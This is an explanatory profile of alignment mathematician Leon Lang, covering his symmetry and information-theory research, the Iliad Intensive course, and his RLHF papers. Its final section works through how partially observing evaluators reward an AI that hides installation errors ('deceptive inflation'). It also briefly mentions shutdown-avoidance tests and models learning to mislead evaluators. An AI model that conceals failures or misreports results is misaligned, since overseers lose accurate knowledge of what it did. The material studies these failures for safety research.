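# Leon Lang's career, research and writing on AI alignment

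## From mathematics in Heidelberg to alignment teaching in London

Leon Lang is a mathematician who works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. Lang is Head of Curriculum Development at Iliad, a nonprofit for applied mathematics in alignment, and is responsible for the content of the Iliad Intensive, a month-long course for people with strong mathematical backgrounds. Before that, Lang did a PhD at the University of Amsterdam. Its second half is the main reason to read Lang, and concerns a common way of training AI systems that relies on people judging what the AI did. Lang and several co-authors proved results about what goes wrong when those people have not seen everything, and what a developer would have to know about them to fix it. Lang also writes on LessWrong, a forum where much of the alignment field argues in public. Lang's highest-scoring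 post there is a long, jointly written review of the natural abstractions hypothesis, the idea that many different minds converge on the same high-level concepts.

An AI agent acts in steps. At each step it is in some state and takes an action, which it picks using a rule called its policy. A reward function scores each step. The return is the weighted sum of these scores over a whole sequence of behaviour, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less (with γ = 1 the return is the plain sum). Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy with a high expected return, but somebody has to write down the reward function first, and nobody knows how to do that for something like "a helpful answer". Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) avoids this by using people's choices. People compare pieces of behaviour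 and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model to those choices, then train a policy to score well on it. The training therefore favours the kind of behaviour people chose, and their choices depend on what they saw.

### Mathematics, with a reading group on the side

Lang completed a bachelor's degree in mathematics at Heidelberg in 2015 and a master's with distinction at Bonn in 2017. Lang's CV of spring 2025 then lists three months as a software assistant at QAware in Munich, followed by a short internship in data analytics at the consultancy Detecon in Cologne. In September 2018 Lang began a master's in artificial intelligence at Amsterdam, finishing in August 2020 with the second-best average among 135 graduates.

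That degree overlapped with an internship from November 2019 to July 2020 at the QUVA Lab, which the chip company Qualcomm and the University of Amsterdam run together. Lang's master's thesis was about the building blocks of equivariant networks, neural networks whose output transforms predictably when the input is rotated or shifted. Qualcomm later applied for a patent on work in this line of research. Lang began the PhD in September 2020. The University of Amsterdam's notice for the resulting thesis, *Mathematical Developments in Abstract Information Theory and Safe Reward Learning*, lists Patrick Forré as supervisor and Rick Quax as co-supervisor. The thesis's first subject was abstract information theory, a field far removed from chatbots.

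Lang's serious interest in AI safety predates the late 2022 stay in Berkeley and began four years before safety became a job. In the first month of the Amsterdam master's, Lang started organising an AI safety reading group for students and kept it going until July 2020. About ten students met every month to discuss technical papers. Lang also attended the Human-aligned AI Summer School in Prague in July 2019. Lang's research was on other topics during this period. Publications between 2019 and 2022 dealt with emergent communication and with symmetry in neural networks, and the PhD added information theory.

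Lang first wrote publicly about alignment in September 2022, before joining any formal programme, posting summaries of more than 60 articles, according to the CV, from the Alignment Fundamentals curriculum, a standard introductory reading course. Eleven days later, Lang published an introductory article on distribution shift, which occurs when an AI system encounters situations unlike those in its training. Both are teaching pieces, and Lang also worked as a teaching assistant on nine courses between 2013 and 2024, from linear algebra and topology to deep learning and foundation models.

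### The change of field

In November 2022 Lang joined ML Alignment and Theory Scholars (MATS), then called SERI MATS, a Berkeley programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers. That winter's cohort had 58 fellows and 17 mentors, according to MATS's alumni page *Wes Gurnee*.

Lang was in the stream on shard theory. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, a postdoc at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, had proposed the theory earlier that year. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises it as the idea that human values are influences on decisions that reinforcement builds up and particular contexts activate. His stay led to two posts. The first was a short Slack conversation about what reward functions mean, which Lang, Pope and Grietzer published in November 2022 with Turner's encouragement. Lang published the second, *Disentangling Shard Theory into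 Atomic Claims*, in January 2023, after Turner had commented on an early draft.

MATS ended in February 2023. That month, within half a year of arriving there as a scholar, Lang began supervising others in SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research. In March, Lang started an internship at CHAI that ran until June. In May, Teun van der Weij, Simon Lermen and Lang posted tests of whether language models avoid being shut down in written scenarios.

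From September 2023 to February 2025, Lang held a grant of over $76,000 from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of AI safety work. Lang describes its purpose as moving the PhD "from abstract information theory to AI safety and alignment". Lang was three years into the doctorate when the grant began and had already made this move in practice, but the funding allowed the second half of the thesis to be on a different subject from the first. From January to March 2024, Lang also visited David Krueger's AI safety lab in Cambridge.

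### The thesis and its date

Sources give two end dates for Lang's PhD, which are probably compatible. The 2025 CV ends the entry in February 2025, when the grant ran out. The university's record of the thesis, *Mathematical developments in abstract information theory and safe reward learning* (2026), gives the award date as 2 February 2026, and that is the date to use. The CV entry reads "PhD Student" and lists no degree, so February 2025 looks like the end of the funded position, or the end that Lang expected at the time, with the writing-up and the defence still to come. Lang's LessWrong profile fits this reading, since it still said "last-year PhD student" when the page already included a post of 26 November 2025. No source seems to state this sequence explicitly.

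In Part I of the 426-page thesis, Lang generalises Claude Shannon's information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and of how much one quantity tells us about another. He looks for the broadest abstract setting in which its fundamental results still hold. Part II is about how reward learning can fail and how to repair it. A reward model can have a low error on its training data and still produce a bad policy, and human evaluators who see only part of an AI's behaviour can end up rewarding deception. Under some conditions, a mathematical model of what those evaluators believe makes it possible to recover the reward function they had in mind.

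In the meantime, Lang kept writing expository posts, publishing four on LessWrong between June and November 2025. Two discuss the link between an object's complexity and its probability, which the Iliad course would also cover. Another is a guide to self-studying ARENA, a well-known course in the engineering side of alignment research. Lang's next job involved the Iliad Intensive, which is easiest to describe by comparison with ARENA.

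### The Iliad Intensive

Iliad runs conferences, incubates research organisations and a journal, and has its own research team. It had already run a pilot residency with PIBBSS, another alignment research organisation. Iliad's *Announcement* of early 2026 split the residency's successor into a three-month Fellowship for mentored research and the Intensive for taught coursework. Good work in the Intensive can lead to a place in the Fellowship.

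The Intensive lasts four weeks, with one module a day, five days a week. Iliad says to "expect more math and less coding" than at ARENA, which trains research engineers, while the Intensive is aimed at foundational research. Days run from ten to six, with about six and a half hours of study, or roughly 130 hours in total. Lectures alternate with reading, discussion, mathematical exercises and some programming. On the reinforcement learning day in April, students could choose between a theoretical problem sheet and ARENA's introductory material. Participants receive $5,000 towards travel and housing.

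The April syllabus listed twenty modules in five clusters. The version the organisers later released has nineteen, plus a page of prerequisites.

The module on the principles of learning starts from three requirements for any learning system. The system must be able to express the true answer, distinguish truth from noise with limited data, and find a good hypothesis in a reasonable time. Students then learn about Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight. It meets the first two requirements but fails the third, because no real computer could carry it out. They next spend a day on "mysteries", studying why deep learning seems to meet all three in practice when classical theory gave little reason to expect it.

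The module on reward learning is close to Lang's own research. It shows that RLHF learns the right objective if human evaluators are Boltzmann-rational, meaning they usually choose the better of two behaviours, and more reliably the further apart the two returns are. It then covers how real people depart from this, for instance when a task is too complex for them to judge. It ends with assistance games, a contested framing of the whole alignment problem in which an AI helps a person whose goals it has to work out. Other modules cover the reverse-engineering of neural networks, idealised agents, debate between AI systems as a way to supervise them, and hidden messages in AI output.

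Getting in was not especially hard at first. Lang told a prospective applicant that the April 2026 cohort took 16 people from 40 applications. When another asked whether undergraduate calculus and probability, plus self-taught linear algebra and real analysis, would be enough, Lang replied that they probably would have been for April. That is a lower bar than "strong backgrounds in mathematics" suggests, though Lang warned that it might rise.

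On 11 May 2026 the team published its teaching materials. In *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials*, Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel (2026) credited around 20 contributors and said they released the materials to make the course better known, invite criticism and let people study on their own. Modules list their learning goals and prerequisites and offer a fast track for people with less time. Some also include notes on how the April teachers ran the day.

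In a fairly open account of the first round, the organisers reported that participants liked the course overall and would recommend it, but that the teaching did not consistently meet the team's standard and the choice of topics did not convince everyone. This is thin evidence in either direction, because it comes from at most sixteen people and the organisers picked the testimonials themselves. There is more independent evidence from Toronto that the materials are useful. Yevgeny Liokumovich taught a graduate course, *Mathematics for AI Safety*, at the Fields Institute in autumn 2026, and the Iliad curriculum is at the top of its suggested readings. A place on a reading list is a modest endorsement, but it came within months of publication, from a mathematician choosing material for his own course.

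Iliad expanded quickly after that. It had first planned three rounds in London in 2026, in April, June and August. In *Announcing: Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs*, it moved the August round to Berkeley, shortened it to three weeks, and added rounds in September, October and November that alternated between London and Berkeley. The course would now run every month instead of every second month, which leaves little time to fix uneven teaching between rounds. Part of the motive was urgency. In a LessWrong post for Iliad about three extra Fellowship cohorts, self embedded agent argued that very capable AI may be close and that the field should therefore bring people in as early as it can. Iliad also advertised for a curriculum developer, who would write course material, do research and mentor fellows.

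The sharpest criticism of the released materials concerned a standard argument in the post for expecting capable agents to have consistent goals. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Somebody can then lead it through a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave it strictly worse off. The conclusion was that any agent that reliably avoids such losses "must behave as if it has consistent preferences representable by a utility function", that is, as if it gave every outcome a number and preferred outcomes with higher numbers.

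A commenter who had written an earlier post against this same inference was surprised that the course included it, and that it did so without citing the post. The commenter added that the controversy had mostly settled in the post's favour, and that the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy had called the course's form of the argument a "weak man", meaning a weak version of a position that has stronger ones.

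An agent that avoids circular preferences need not have a utility function, because it may have gaps in its preferences. For example, it might prefer a job in Paris to the same job at slightly lower pay, but have no preference between either of these and a job in Rome. No set of numbers can represent this, because Rome would need the same number as both Paris jobs, and those two need different numbers. Even without a utility function, the agent can avoid losses by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. If it gives up the higher-paid Paris job for Rome, it will then refuse to swap Rome for the lower-paid one.

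A reply in the thread accepted the point and tried to explain why the argument persuades people anyway. For many real tasks, the measure of success does rank every outcome. More profit is better than less, and a charity may want the most impact per dollar. The reply also raised the question of what an agent with deliberate gaps in its preferences would look like if it did such work well. The question concerned a proposal to build agents with no preference between being shut down sooner or later, so that they have no reason to resist. It's a reasonable question, and useful agents may mostly end up with complete preferences. But that would be because of the tasks people set them, whereas the course had presented it as a consequence of not being exploitable.

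## Mathematical research on symmetry and information

### Networks with symmetry built in

If someone turns a microscope slide by 90 degrees, a neural network that outlines the cells in the image should produce the same outlines, turned by 90 degrees. A network that guarantees this is equivariant to rotation. An ordinary convolutional neural network (CNN) guarantees equivariance only for shifts. It slides a small pattern of weights, the kernel, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position, so a shifted image gives a shifted output. It has no such guarantee for rotation, so it has to learn from examples what a cell looks like at each angle.

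The remedy is to restrict the kernel. Let x be a position relative to the kernel's centre and g a transformation such as a rotation, so that gx is the place to which g moves x. The kernel has a matrix K(x) at each position, which turns the input features there into a contribution to the output features. Rotating an image moves its features around, and it may also change them. A brightness value stays as it is, but an arrow for wind direction has to turn. The matrices ρ_in(g) and ρ_out(g) describe this change for the input and output features. The network is equivariant if

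K(gx) = ρ_out(g) K(x) ρ_in(g)⁻¹

for every position x and every g in the chosen group G of transformations. So the value of the kernel at one position determines its value at every position that G can reach from there.

The simplest interesting case has rotations of the plane, a greyscale image as input and an arrow at each pixel as output. Brightness does not change under rotation, so ρ_in(g) is just 1, while ρ_out(g) is the usual 2×2 rotation matrix. K(x) is then a column of two numbers. Pick them freely at one point at distance r from the centre, say (a, b) at angle 0. The constraint fixes the kernel at every other angle θ on that circle:

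K(r, θ) = (a cos θ − b sin θ, a sin θ + b cos θ).

Two free numbers, a and b, now replace a free pair of numbers at every angle. The first sets how strongly the arrows point away from the centre, and the second sets how strongly they circulate around it. If the output were a brightness value like the input, the kernel would have to be constant on each circle, so it could not distinguish a horizontal edge from a vertical one. This is one reason for such networks to use arrows and more complicated features internally.

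By 2020 researchers had derived the constraint in general but solved it only for particular groups. In *A Wigner-Eckart Theorem for Group Equivariant Convolution Kernels*, Lang and Weiler (2020) solved it for every compact group. Compact groups include all finite groups and the groups of rotations and reflections about a fixed point in any number of dimensions. Shifts do not form a compact group, but convolution is already equivariant to them.

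The method comes from quantum mechanics, where physicists had already encountered nearly the same equation. A particle's momentum has three operators, one per direction, and if the particle's state rotates, the three expected values must rotate like an ordinary vector. This requirement relates the entries of the operators' matrices to each other. According to the Wigner–Eckart theorem, for given quantum numbers j, l and J, a single number determines all (2J+1)(2j+1)(2l+1) entries, or 27 entries when all three quantum numbers equal 1. The other factors in the entries come from the Clebsch–Gordan coefficients, which depend on the symmetry and not on the particular operator.

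Lang and Weiler proved the counterpart for kernels, which builds every admissible kernel from harmonic functions (waves on a circle, a sphere or a similar space), Clebsch–Gordan coefficients, and matrices that commute with the symmetry. The free parameters belong to these matrices. In the planar example, the waves are cos θ and sin θ, and the coefficients are trivial because the input is a plain number. Exactly two independent real matrices, the identity and the quarter turn, commute with all rotations, so the kernel has two free parameters, a and b. Physicists work with complex numbers, where each basic building block of a symmetry has only one commuting matrix up to scale. Neural networks normally use real numbers, where there can be more, so the theorem had to be more general than the original.

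Lang did this work during the internship at the QUVA Lab. According to Lang's CV, the paper was in the top 2% of submissions to ICLR 2021, a leading machine learning conference, by average initial review score. Qualcomm's patent application followed in October 2022.

The theorem was awkward to use in practice because it works on one orbit at a time, an orbit being the set of points that G can reach from a given point. For all rotations of the plane, the orbits are circles. For quarter turns, each orbit has only four points, so a programmer had to choose many orbits and combine them. A poor choice leads to aliasing, where a coarse pixel grid misrepresents fine detail and the network stops being properly equivariant. *A Program to Build E(n)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* (Cesa, Lang and Weiler, 2022) starts instead from smooth functions on the whole space that already transform predictably under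 all rotations and reflections, then adapts them to whichever smaller group the user wants. Adding a new symmetry mostly requires knowing the group's basic building blocks. Cesa, Lang and Weiler released the method as a software library, escnn.

Their main tests used ModelNet10, a collection of 3D shapes that the network has to classify. They rotated the shapes in random directions in one version and only around the vertical axis in the other.

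| Symmetry built into the network | Accuracy, shapes rotated in any direction | Accuracy, shapes rotated around the vertical axis |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary CNN) | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| Rotations around one axis | 86.9% | 91.9% |
| All 3D rotations (best variant) | 89.5% | 89.8% |

Matching the network's symmetry to that of the data improved the result by seven points in the first test. In the second, a network with too much symmetry did worse than one with none, probably because it had to treat an upright chair and a toppled one alike. Adding reflections to the rotations around the vertical axis gave 92.3%, but an earlier network by Worrall and Brostow had reached 94.2%. On the freely rotated shapes, a network with the symmetries of an icosahedron had the best result, 90.0%, compared with 88.2% for the same kind of network with the older orbit-by-orbit kernels.

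The gains elsewhere were small. Accuracy on rotated handwritten digits rose from 96.3% to 96.7%. The error in predicting how strongly molecules bind to proteins fell from 1.419 to 1.380, with overlapping error bars. Cesa and colleagues called the comparison exploratory, which seems right.

Research on such kernels continued with *Bases of Steerable Kernels for Equivariant CNNs* (2026), which extended it to the Lorentz group, the non-compact symmetry group of special relativity. It seems unsettled whether building symmetry into a network is still better than training a large ordinary network on rotated examples. The answer probably depends on how much data there is and how exact the symmetry is.

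### Information diagrams

In information theory, Lang again took a known theorem and generalised it.

The entropy of a random quantity X is the average uncertainty about it before anyone looks:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a flip of a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The mutual information of two variables X and Y measures how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is defined as I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), where H(X) and H(Y) are the entropies of X and Y, and H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. Two independent coin flips have 0 bits of mutual information, and a fair coin flip and an accurate report of it have 1 bit.

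An information diagram shows X and Y as overlapping discs. The area of each disc is its variable's entropy, the overlap is their mutual information, and the total area covered is the joint entropy H(X,Y). The part of Y outside X is H(Y|X), the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Adding a third disc, Z, makes seven regions. The middle region is I(X;Y;Z) = I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|Z), the information X and Y share minus what they share once Z is known.

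The middle region can be negative. Suppose X and Y are two fair coin flips, and Z is their xor, which is 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ. Knowing one of the three gives no information about either of the others, so each pair shares 0 bits. But once Z is known, X determines Y, so I(X;Y|Z) is 1 bit and the middle region is 0 − 1 = −1 bit. Each of the three regions that belong to exactly two discs holds 1 bit, and the regions that belong to only one disc hold 0, so the whole diagram still adds up to 3 − 1 = 2 bits, the correct total for two coin flips.

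Hu's theorem (1962) shows that this bookkeeping works for any number of variables. In *Information Decomposition Diagrams Applied beyond Shannon Entropy* (2022), Lang, Baudot and colleagues looked for the properties that make the theorem true. The paper appeared in the journal Compositionality in 2025.

The theorem requires a commutative, idempotent monoid, which is a way of combining objects where order and grouping do not matter and combining an object with itself adds nothing. It also needs values that one can add and subtract, and a rule for conditioning these values on an object, such that conditioning on two objects in turn is the same as conditioning once on their combination. Finally, it needs the chain rule, H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X). None of these requirements involves probabilities, and anything that meets them has an information diagram.

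The most interesting example is Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints a string x and then halts. It applies to a single string, so it needs no probability distribution. Strings do not quite meet the first requirement, since writing x twice gives a different string from writing it once. But a short fixed program can convert one into the other, so their complexities differ by at most a constant. The chain rule also holds up to a constant for Gregory Chaitin's version of complexity, and together these approximations are enough for a diagram with small errors.

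Lang and colleagues then showed that, for well-behaved distributions over longer and longer strings, the average size of each overlap per bit becomes the same in this diagram as in the ordinary one. If someone repeats the coin example n times and writes the results as three strings, the middle region of the complexity diagram will therefore average about −n bits.

The theorem also covers Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the generalisation error in machine learning. The authors say their proof is very similar to one Yeung gave in 1991. Because the theorem is so general, a region in one of the new diagrams may have no obvious meaning. They interpreted the overlap of two discs for Kullback–Leibler divergence and generalisation error, but left most other interpretations to later work.

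*Abstract Markov Random Fields* (2024), which Lang wrote with Clélia de Mulatier, Rick Quax and Patrick Forré, builds on this work. In a Markov random field, each variable depends directly only on its neighbours in a network. The simplest example is a chain from X to Y to Z, where X gives no further information about Z once Y is known, so the region of the diagram shared by X and Z but outside Y is empty. The theory describes such structures in general by their effects on the diagram, for entropy and other measures of information. Lang's thesis, *Mathematical developments in abstract information theory and safe reward learning*, uses a Kullback–Leibler diagram to interpret the second law of thermodynamics in a special case. A standard informational form of that law is that two distributions evolving under the same random process never move further apart.

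### Three expository posts

Lang came back to Kolmogorov complexity on LessWrong in 2025, partly because Iliad wanted to understand why learning machines seem to prefer simple solutions. *The Coding Theorem*, from August, proves a classic result by Leonid Levin. Feed a universal computer a program made of coin flips, and let m(x) be the probability that it prints the string x and halts. Programs must be prefix-free, meaning that no valid program is the beginning of another, so that the machine knows where each one ends. The theorem says that, for some constant C that does not depend on x,

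2^(−K(x)) ≤ m(x) ≤ C · 2^(−K(x)).

The first inequality is easy, since the coin flips produce the shortest program with probability 2^(−K(x)). The second is harder, because it requires showing that a string made likely by an enormous number of long programs also has a short one. Lang proves this by constructing the short program. His procedure runs all programs in parallel and keeps an estimate of m(x), which rises whenever another program prints x. Each time the estimate passes a new power of ½, x gets a codeword whose length is roughly the exponent. There are always enough codewords, because the probabilities of all strings add up to at most 1. A fixed decoder can recover x from its codeword by rerunning the procedure, so the decoder and codeword together form a short program for x.

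Lang credited OpenAI's o3 model with the idea of running the programs in parallel. The comments included a clarification of "prefix-free" but no serious objection. In a footnote thanking Daniel Filan, Lang noted that for plain Kolmogorov complexity, without the prefix-free condition, the result holds only up to a logarithmic error.

In November, *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* applied similar ideas to prediction. Lang proves that generating the history of the world with a random program is equivalent to first drawing a probabilistic law of nature and then drawing the history from that law. The chance of drawing a given law is the chance that random code begins with a description of it. Laws with short descriptions therefore get more weight, but so do laws with very many descriptions. If a computer can approximate the true law from below, someone who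 predicts with this weighted mixture of laws, updating on what has happened so far, makes a finite total error over an infinite future. That error is at most the negative logarithm of the true law's initial probability.

The usual presentation weights each law by its Kolmogorov complexity instead. Lang finds this arbitrary, but concedes that it is probably the better basis for further theory. Lang's own weights can change drastically with the choice of universal computer, and they probably cannot be approximated from below.

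A commenter raised the best objection, asking why the difference matters if both sets of weights give the same predictions up to a constant factor. Lang answered with an example in which law A consists of flipping a coin and then following law B or law C. Giving all three laws a weight of one third leads to the same predictions as giving B and C a half each. Lang first claimed a practical difference, because someone who puts all the weight on A can never shift it to another law. The commenter pointed out that A's own predictions would still shift towards B or C as evidence came in, and Lang crossed out the word "practical". The commenter was right about prediction, but the two sets of weights still differ in elegance and in the error bound one can prove. Another reader noted that some designs for idealised agents use the weights directly, so the difference could matter there.

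The post also claims to justify Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, which philosophers dispute. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) critically examines this supposed justification and argues that the approach fails to meet two plausible computability requirements for a universal predictor. His argument generalises one by Hilary Putnam, whose basic method is to construct, for any computable predictor, a sequence that always contradicts its predictions.

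Lang had also concluded that short descriptions and high probability do not always match for laws, as opposed to finite strings. Mironov (2026), in *Failure of the coding theorem for randomized stopping machines*, found that they can also fail to match for rules about when to stop along a sequence. The work came from a proposal for agents that hand control to a mentor in certain situations. It is not a response to Lang's post, and Lang's theorem about finite strings still holds. The paper's statement of contributions credits Cole Wyeth with the problem and GPT-5.6 Sol with the main proof. It does not mention Lang, although Wyeth had given feedback on Lang's Solomonoff post.

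The most popular of the three posts was the least technical. *X explains Z% of the variance in Y*, from June 2025, began with a group chat in which Lang admitted to not knowing what that phrase meant. Lang argues that common explanations online confuse the variance that X explains with the variance that a particular model of X explains. The share that X itself explains is

1 − E[Var(Y|X)] / Var(Y),

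where Var(Y|X) is the variance of Y that remains for a given value of X, and E averages it over the values of X. If Y is X² and X is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, the best straight line explains nothing, yet X explains 100%.

The best objection in the comments on the post was that even this number depends on the population, so it is not a fact about how X and Y are related. If Y is X plus independent noise with variance 1, X explains 90% of the variance in Y when X has variance 9 and 50% when X has variance 1, though the effect of X on Y is the same in both cases. The commenter's example was vitamin C, which may predict health less well than it used to because most people now get enough of it. Another commenter replied that Lang's distinction still makes sense within a given population. That is a fair defence of the definition, but it does not justify the common habit of reading the percentage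 as a measure of how much X matters.

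## What human feedback can and cannot teach an AI

The three papers in the second part of Lang's thesis are about reward learning and start from two weaknesses of RLHF. A reward model may be inaccurate for behaviour that was rare in its training data, and the people whose choices it learns from may be mistaken about what the AI did.

### Low error, high regret

Suppose an AI can do a job properly, which is worth 1, or take a shortcut, which is worth 0. The shortcut makes up one in a thousand examples in the training data. The reward model scores the proper job correctly but gives the shortcut a 5. Its average error on the data is only 0.001 × 5 = 0.005, yet a policy that maximises the model's score takes the shortcut every time. That policy's regret, the gap between its true expected return and the best achievable, is 1, the worst possible in this example.

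The numbers are invented, but *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, which Lang wrote with Lukas Fluri, Joar Skalse and others for the 2025 machine learning conference ICML, studies this problem. Lang explains in the abstract of the thesis, *Mathematical developments in abstract information theory and safe reward learning*, that optimising a policy against the reward model changes which behaviour occurs, and that this can cause significant regret despite the model's low error. Optimisation favours high scores, so it tends to find the behaviour that the model overrates.

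A common precaution is to penalise the policy for moving away from the behaviour in the data. With the usual penalty, the best policy picks each option with probability proportional to its frequency in the data times e^(score/τ), where a larger τ means a stronger penalty. In the example, the policy takes the shortcut 5% of the time at τ = 1 and 75% of the time at τ = 0.5. So the penalty can help, but the right strength depends on the size of an error nobody has noticed.

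Collecting more comparisons that include the shortcut would also fix this reward model, but only if the people making them could tell the shortcut from the job done properly.

### Evaluators who see only a log

In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues isolated that situation by assuming unlimited comparisons and no error in fitting the reward model. The situation is common. For example, people who rate a chatbot's answer usually have not seen the web pages the chatbot read. Lang worked on the paper with researchers at CHAI, and it appeared at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference.

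In the paper's main example, an AI installs software and the human evaluator sees only a log. A failed installation is worth −5 if the error message appears in the log. If the AI suppresses the message, the failure is worth −5 − r, where r measures how much the evaluator minds the concealment. Doing nothing is worth 0 and leaves the same empty log as a hidden failure.

For example, if r = 1, a hidden failure is worth −6. Suppose that on seeing an empty log, the evaluator thinks it 80% likely that the AI did nothing and 20% likely that it hid a failure. The evaluator's estimate is then 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2, which overestimates the value of a hidden failure by 4.8. Since −1.2 is higher than the −5 for a visible failure, the evaluator prefers the worse behaviour. The evaluator would prefer the visible failure only if they thought a hidden one more than 5/6 likely.

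In general, let G(s) be the true return of a sequence of states s, and O(s) what the evaluator sees of it. The evaluator's belief B(s′|o) is the probability they give to the sequence s′ after observing o. Their estimate of the return is

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′|O(s)) G(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible sequences s′. A Boltzmann-rational evaluator prefers sequence s to sequence t with probability

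σ(β[G_obs(s) − G_obs(t)]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

and β > 0 sets how reliably they pick the one they think better. With β = 1, the evaluator in the example prefers the hidden failure to the visible one about 98% of the time. If they could see everything, they would do so 27% of the time.

Ordinary RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. Because σ is invertible, the choice frequencies determine the differences between the evaluator's estimates. The reward model therefore learns G_obs instead of G, up to a constant that does not affect which policy is best. Training then maximises J_obs(π), the average of G_obs under the policy π, when it should maximise J(π), the average of G. The proof assumes deterministic observations, meaning the same state always looks the same to the evaluator. The result also applies to direct preference optimisation, a popular method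 that skips the separate reward model.

Lang explained the work in an October 2024 LessWrong post, also called *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Replying to a commenter there, Lang agreed that even if developers knew the evaluator's estimate for every observation, "we'd still be doomed". The estimates themselves are the problem, so a better way of extracting them would not help.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

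For each sequence, the overestimation error E⁺ is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and the underestimation error E⁻ is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs. Either error is 0 if there is no such excess. Averaging these errors over the sequences a policy π produces gives E⁺(π) and E⁻(π).

Lang and colleagues define two failures, each relative to a reference policy, here the truly best one. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better than the reference (higher J_obs) and the evaluator overestimates it more (higher E⁺). A policy shows *overjustification* if the evaluator underestimates it less than it does the reference (lower E⁻), but the policy achieves less (lower J).

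The full example has two steps. Installing drivers is worth 1, and then successfully installing a second package, CUDA, is worth another 10. The second step has a 50% chance of success, and the beliefs about a log that stops after the drivers are still 80/20. Under these assumptions, the main options compare as follows.

| Policy | True value J | Apparent value J_obs | E⁺ | E⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
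| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −0.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Install CUDA, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Install CUDA, errors hidden | 3 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 0 |

Ordinary RLHF picks the last row, a case of deceptive inflation. Overjustification arises if the chance of success drops to 10% and the evaluator's suspicion rises to 90%. Stopping is then best, with a true value of 1, but the evaluator suspects a cover-up and values it at −4.4. An open attempt is worth −2.5, and the evaluator values it correctly. RLHF therefore trains the AI to attempt an installation that fails nine times out of ten, just to show that it is hiding nothing. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting going over last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

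Their central theorem assumes deterministic observations and compares a truly best policy, π*, with a policy that maximises J_obs, π_obs. If neither policy is also optimal by the other's measure, then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

The proof takes a few lines. For any sequence, G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻, because at most one of the two errors is nonzero. Averaging over a policy's behaviour gives

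J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π).

By assumption, J_obs(π_obs) is greater than J_obs(π*), and J(π*) is greater than J(π_obs). Add these two positive gaps together and use the equation to replace each J_obs − J. The result is

[E⁺(π_obs) − E⁺(π*)] + [E⁻(π*) − E⁻(π_obs)] > 0.

At least one bracket must be positive. If the first is positive, π_obs has a higher overestimation error and a higher J_obs, which is deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, π_obs has a lower underestimation error and a lower J, which is overjustification.

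The theorem classifies the ways RLHF can go wrong when evaluators miss something, but it does not estimate how often this happens or how much harm it does. The result also depends heavily on its definitions, and the definition of "deceptive" does not require the AI to intend anything. There is still some evidence that the effect is real. Lang and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, in which language models learned to mislead evaluators who had a partial view or limited time.

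### Would better evaluators solve it?

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people are not Boltzmann-rational. They defend the assumption as optimistic and argue that real evaluators will probably cause problems at least as bad. Filan (2024) also discussed the limits of human rationality with Emmons, one of the paper's three main contributors, in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP.

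At least some failures come from the evaluator's missing information and would remain under any model of human choice, as a small example shows. An AI can choose A, B or C. C is best, but it occasionally turns into A by accident. B and C look identical to the evaluator, so the reward model has to give them the same score, whatever rule the evaluator uses to choose. If that score is higher than A's, the AI picks B, because C would sometimes turn into A and score lower. If it is lower than A's, the AI picks A. It therefore never has a reason to prefer C.

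An evaluator who knows that this AI always hides its errors would no longer find a log that stops after the drivers ambiguous. Lang and colleagues proved that J_obs equals J when the evaluator knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly about it. Such an evaluator is still wrong about individual cases, but the overestimates and underestimates cancel on average. Partial observability therefore does not always mislead. But this evaluator would not need the log, because they could calculate the policy's expected return directly. They would also have to update their knowledge as the policy changes throughout training.

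The analysis assumes that what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the environment. This excludes an AI that reports its own results, which probably makes matters worse. For instance, an AI that manages someone's savings could tell them that the savings are growing when they are not.

### What a known belief can recover

If the developers know the evaluator's belief exactly and take it into account, they can attribute a choice to what the evaluator thought had happened. Lang proved that the choices then determine the true return function up to a constant and a remainder that the paper calls the *ambiguity*. The ambiguity contains every change to the returns that could come from a reward function and that leaves all of the evaluator's estimates the same. In symbols, it is ker B ∩ im Γ, where the belief matrix B turns returns into the evaluator's estimates and Γ turns a reward function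 into returns.

The CUDA example has such an ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI had suppressed error messages, and both cases are worth 11. If the evaluator thinks the two cases equally likely, a return function that gives 21 to success with suppressed errors and 1 to success without them leads to the same estimate, 11, and so the same choices. An AI trained on that return function would always suppress errors. No amount of feedback on these logs could rule out that function, even with a perfect model of the evaluator.

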